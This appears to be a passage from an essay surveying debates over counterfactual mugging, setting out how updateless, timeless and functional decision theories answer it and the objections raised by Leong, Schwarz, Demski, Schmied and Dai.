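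This makes paying much more appealing, but partly because it changes the problem. The rich person's money helps someone who needs it, so kindness is already a reason to give, whereas Omega doesn't need your $100. Newcomers who start here get a good sense of why someone might honor a bargain that nobody made. But they could easily mistake UDT for a form of generosity, when a UDT agent that cares only about its own money still pays Omega.

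### From TDT to functional decision theory

More recent introductions tend to present functional decision theory (FDT) instead of TDT. In its standard form, FDT combines TDT's account of what you are choosing with UDT's rule of not updating on observations before choosing, so an FDT agent pays Omega.

The change was partly due to the audience. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a discussion between people at MIRI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, one participant explains that a philosopher might regard FDT as a framework for all MIRI-style approaches. The FDT paper calls it a single theory because Yudkowsky and Soares were writing for mainstream philosophers. People around MIRI are more inclined to split such approaches up and might count eight theories among ten algorithms, but a single name is more convenient for an introduction.

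It does hide a disagreement. Soares has said that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs and would prefer something closer to EDT's way of conditioning on a decision. As the participant in the MIRI discussion remembered it, Dai declined to co-author the paper partly because of its emphasis.

*VDT*, a spoof posted on LessWrong around April Fools' Day 2025, shows what its readers could take for granted by then. It lists CDT, EDT and FDT as the common theories and runs through the standard problems. On counterfactual mugging, it says only that "FDT thinks you should pay." When a digit of pi replaces the coin, the answer is "complicated" for FDT, while everyone else can say "lol no." The spoof proposes doing whatever the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet thinks has the best vibes. One commenter, who agreed with all of FDT's answers, was surprised that Claude opposed paying Omega.

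The list omits TDT, so a reader who starts there first sees counterfactual mugging as a dispute between FDT and the older theories. It also omits UDT, but commenters arguing about the digit of pi use the name without explaining it.

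## Objections to paying and the replies

People who refuse to pay Omega can still agree with UDT that a plan to pay was worth $4,950 on average before the toss, and that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. They deny that this matters now, because the coin has landed, the reward branch isn't real, and paying loses $100.

### The commitment nobody made

The usual reply is that you would have committed yourself to paying if you had heard about the game in time. Chris Leong objected in a 2019 LessWrong discussion that you didn't commit and never had the chance, so someone has to explain why you should act as though you did. In Newcomb's problem, if you act like a committed one-boxer, you find that you were in effect committed all along and the million is there, whereas refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging just confirms that you never committed,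 and you still have your $100.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point about Newcomb's problem in *Posts on: Decision Theory*. He thinks it uncontroversial that you should commit to one-boxing before the prediction if you can. But this kind of commitment, which some philosophers call "binding", makes your future self carry out the plan without deciding anything. The value of binding yourself therefore doesn't settle what an unbound person should choose.

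*On Functional Decision Theory*, also by Schwarz, sets out the standard view that it is sometimes better to be irrational. In its example, Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy is considering blackmailing him. She knows that paying her would hurt him less than exposure, so she blackmails him. If she knew that he would irrationally refuse, she would leave him alone. On this view, being someone who pays Omega could be an advantage even though paying is irrational.

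A better reply doesn't rely on the past commitment. In the 2019 discussion, one defender of paying argued that we do decision theory ahead of time to guide later choices. Anyone now considering how to respond to Omega hasn't seen the coin land, and from that position paying is the better policy. If a CDT agent asked which way of deciding has the highest expected value by its present estimate, it would choose to reason like a UDT agent in future muggings.

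Leong thought that appealing to the average was circular, because the average is supposed to show that unreal branches count but already includes one. The defender answered that both results are open to us while we are thinking about the problem. The defender added that the alternative is circular too, because every theory comes out best by its own standard if you judge it by the expected value it calculates once you are in the situation.

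This is a strong argument for becoming a payer, and Leong accepted it for future muggings. It is a much weaker argument for the person Nesov describes, who has never thought about such games and hears of this one after the toss. The defender came close to conceding this, saying that an agent with no relevant experience could reasonably do anything in a single mugging, though it shouldn't keep refusing forever.

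Leong also mentioned that you might pay simply because your case for refusing could be wrong. Paying has an expected gain of $4,950 if UDT is right and loses $100 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile once you give UDT more than about a 2% chance of being right, close to Leong's own figure of one in 50. That is sensible advice if you actually face Omega and think dollars are comparable across the two views, but it doesn't show which view is correct.

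### When Omega asks on both sides

Leong did come to think that people should reason updatelessly, because of the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, the symmetric game in which Omega asks for money on both sides of the coin and rewards you if you would have paid on the other side. There are four policies:

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
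| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

Suppose you see heads and treat what you would have done on tails as fixed. Paying costs you $100 either way, so you refuse. If you would reason the same way on tails, you get nothing. You can't defend refusing by saying that only real money counts, because someone who pays actually gains $9,900.

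cousin_it couldn't think of a game in which the opposite happens, so that someone who ignores the other result does better for certain. There can't be one, as long as both results have some probability and Omega responds only to what you would do. A UDT agent picks the policy with the highest average over the two results, and a policy that does worse than another on both can't have the highest average.

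But to collect the $9,900, you only have to treat your choices on heads and tails as products of the same reasoning, so that if you pay on one you also pay on the other. You don't have to care about money in the outcome that didn't happen. One commenter pointed out that this correlation might be enough even for an EDT agent. The reply was that the two versions of you see different results, so their choices aren't necessarily linked.

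TDT's recommendation depends on that link. If a TDT agent models both choices as one computation, setting its output to "pay" gains $9,900 on the side of the coin it has seen. If it models them as two computations, paying loses $100 again. A single computation seems the better model because the two requests differ only in which side of the coin Omega names.

A TDT agent could therefore pay in the symmetric game and still refuse in Nesov's. This in-between position rests on a principle, although Leong considered it an unprincipled fudge. The agent counts every effect of its decision on money it may really receive, including effects that run through a prediction. In Nesov's game, the only such effect is the loss of $100. The symmetric game is good evidence that what you would have done on another result can matter, but it gives no reason to value the unreal branch for its own sake, which paying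 Omega requires.

### A predictor who rewards refusal

A commenter on Nesov's original post invented a second predictor, No-mega, which asks you for nothing. It predicts whether you would have paid if you had met Omega instead and been asked for $100, and it gives you $10,000 if you would have refused.

The commenter then imagined a box that releases No-mega with probability p and otherwise releases Omega, who tosses the coin as usual, and asked what you should commit to before opening the box.

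- Pay Omega if asked: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Refuse: p × $10,000

Paying is better only if p is below about 33.1%. When p is one third, the prize for payers and the prize for refusers are equally likely, so the $100 cost makes refusing better.

The commenter concluded that explanations of why UDT pays are incomplete. That's right, but it doesn't refute UDT, because Nesov's problem contains only Omega and UDT's advice always depends on the prior. The theory is harder to apply outside the thought experiment. A UDT agent that sees Omega come out of the box still has to consider No-mega, because it goes on weighing possibilities that its observations exclude. To decide whether to pay the predictor in front of it, the agent needs to know how likely all the other possible predictors were.

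### The money goes to another possible self

People often defend one-boxing by saying that one-boxers end up rich. This defense doesn't apply to counterfactual mugging, which *Counterfactual Mugging* calls a "mixed-upside" case because the benefit goes to another possible self.

If a thousand people play Nesov's game, each with a separate coin, those who would pay leave with $4,950 on average, and those who would refuse leave with nothing. But among the people Omega asks for money, every refuser is $100 better off than every payer. Which group does better depends on whether you count the people whose coins landed the other way, so comparing winnings can't settle the argument.

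Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, offers another reason to be updateless. Barnett defends a version of CDT that evaluates policies and refuses to condition on some of the agent's observations. Barnett admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that the refusal is necessary for taking account of predictors and simulations, and becomes a virtue when an agent needs to give reliable assurances. The argument about assurances works well for Parfit's Hitchhiker, who gets a ride because the driver can rely on being paid, but in Nesov's game the person who hands over the $100 gets nothing for being reliable.

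Dai has suggested that disagreements like this come partly from what people value. Humans seem to have indexical values, meaning that they care especially about whichever person they turn out to be. Before the toss you care about both of your possible futures, and afterward only about the one you are in. A UDT agent can care more about one possible self than another, but its observations can't change those weights. Dai thinks this difference helps explain why the theory's advice looks bizarre to many people.

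This objection has the most force for human beings, since it doesn't depend on UDT agents making any mistake in reasoning, only on their wanting something that most people don't. But indexical values are unstable in anyone who can change them, because anyone who holds them would have a reason to fix the weights before the next toss.

### Paying every week for the same toss

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, decision theory researcher Abram Demski imagines that you pay Omega and it comes back a week later to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. It says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have brought you $10,000 for each week in which it predicted you would pay.

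A UDT agent pays every time. Its prior still gives each result a probability of one half, so it judges the hundredth payment to be as good as the first. By then, it has paid $10,000 for the sake of a branch it has known to be unreal for almost two years.

Some readers saw no problem with this, and one said it was much like a single mugging with a recurring payment. That seems right. If the first payment is worth making, repetition alone doesn't make the later ones foolish, provided you can afford them and value each dollar equally.

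Demski's second example is more worrying. Suppose your prior gave you a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there greatly reward anyone whose overall policy is to update. You then find yourself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. A UDT agent refuses because the lizards reward the policy of updating, even though it knows it isn't in Lizard World. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world it is in, but a broad prior includes many strange worlds, and a UDT agent never stops taking them into account. One reader objected that as many worlds may punish updating as reward it. Demski admitted overstating the problem but doubted that everything would cancel out.

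The remedy is to let the agent revise its prior. In the original idea of open-minded updatelessness, the agent does this when it becomes aware of new possibilities or thinks harder about what its prior should be. Demski sketches a simpler rule called Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT, but its prior includes everything it had observed up to some earlier date, which keeps moving forward. If that date is always a year behind the present, for example, the agent pays for a fresh toss but stops paying for the same one after about 52 weeks.

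Demski doesn't insist on this rule. Its obvious drawback is that the agent would initially want to bind itself to keep paying after the year is up, since by its prior every further payment is a good deal. UDT was supposed to remove such conflicts between earlier and later selves. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would keep its own decision procedure, and that an agent with a broad prior would probably change it out of ignorance.

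His deeper argument is that we don't know which prior is right. If you were building an AI and had two candidates for the prior that humans really endorse, you would want it to find out which was correct rather than compromise between them forever. This is persuasive about Lizard World, which few people would want in their prior at such a high probability, but less so about the coin. A fair coin landing against you doesn't show that one half was the wrong probability, yet Eventual Learning discards the reward branch just as it discards Lizard World.

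Demski also describes UDT as a bargain between the hypotheses in the prior. The weight of each hypothesis would depend on what it can negotiate, so even a fair coin might not get equal weights, and the bargain might allow only a limited number of payments. But as he acknowledges, the branch that gains from the mugging has nothing to offer the branch that pays. In Nash bargaining, a standard method for dividing gains, nobody accepts a deal that leaves them worse off than no deal, so the paying branch would refuse to give up $100. Demski therefore has to suppose that the payment is part of a larger bargain. The symmetric game already includes such a bargain, since each side gives up $100 and receives $10,000. A bargaining agent would therefore pay in the symmetric game and refuse in Nesov's, just as a TDT agent might.

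### When the coin is a digit of pi

In an ordinary toss, the coin could have landed differently, as far as anyone knew. The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces the coin with the millionth digit of pi. Omega asks for money if the digit is even, and by then you can calculate it. Once you have, you know that the reward branch is logically impossible.

The post nevertheless gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI that can't yet calculate the digit has to write a successor that can. Deciding whether the successor will pay amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it's even. An AI that treats unknown digits like unknown coin flips will take the bet. To stay consistent with that choice, the successor has to keep caring about the case where the digit is odd after proving that it's even.

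Nesov thought that not paying seemed right here. In UDT, you normally learn from an observation only where you are within a fixed collection of possible worlds. When you calculate a digit, you learn what is in the collection, which can change how good you think the whole strategy is. Another commenter doubted that the problem makes sense. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would do after verifying that it's even, but anyone who verified it correctly would find that it's odd. One suggestion was that Omega should go by whichever answer has the shorter proof. The reply was that an agent might then lose the prize merely because the digit was easy to calculate.

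The successor argument seems to show that if you don't know the digit when you build an agent, you should build one that pays. But the answer then depends on how much you know at that moment. Nobody would design an agent to pay on the first digit of pi, because everyone knows it's 3. UDT uses the prior but doesn't specify how much knowledge it should include.

### Keeping faith with your past self

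A more recent proposal gives up the claim that paying is rational. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* suggests making one "great commitment" now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. You then pay Omega out of loyalty to your past self. Schmied says this leads to the same choices as FDT, and describes the subject as the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

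This answers Leong's complaint for anyone who makes the commitment before meeting Omega, even if they have never heard of the game. It's less clear why they should keep it once the coin has landed. Schmied compares the commitment to telling yourself to get up early, which can work even if you don't feel like it in the morning. If the commitment leaves you no choice, it's what Schwarz calls binding, and there is no decision to evaluate. If you can still back out, the question of whether you should pay remains.

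A commenter on the post thought that the best algorithm to choose doesn't always produce the rational act, and compared this to the conflict between following the best rules and doing the most good in each case. Schmied disagreed, because he believes that the apparently irrational act is correct but that its defenders haven't properly explained why. He offers commitment theory mainly as a way to reach skeptics.

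Schwarz uses an example to argue that following the best plan is not always wise. You choose between two doors. The left door leads to a box with $7, and the right door leads to a black box and a white box, of which you may take one. A psychologist has put $10 in the one she thinks you would take. If you don't know which one that is and you regard the contents as fixed, both plans for going right are worth $5, so the best plan is to go left. But if you just went right and took whichever box you felt like, you would probably find $10. A UDT agent avoids this problem because its policy also determines the prediction, which makes "go right and take black" worth $10. The example is a problem for people who choose whole plans but evaluate them as a CDT agent would.

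### Dai's own doubts

Dai objected that Schmied's proposal gives up on the word "rational" too early. There might still be an account of rationality on which we should always do what is rational, without having to force ourselves into anything.

But Dai no longer presents UDT as that account. At first it seemed to solve several problems at once, including counterfactual mugging. Dai later listed seven problems that it had raised or left open, and was unsure whether it was "even on the right track". The list begins with indexical values and includes the lack of an obvious way to be updateless about logic. Dai also points out that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and work out what depends on its output. Humans can't do this, so it's unclear how they should apply the theory.

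When asked about counterfactual mugging, Dai called it an interesting puzzle without a definitive answer. Dai was unsure whether to pay, but more confident that we should build AIs that pay. The other person replied that people often conflate whether it is rational to be updateless, whether we should build updateless AIs, and whether advanced AIs will make themselves updateless. Dai partly agreed, and noted that the doubt about whether humans should pay was already the first item on the list.
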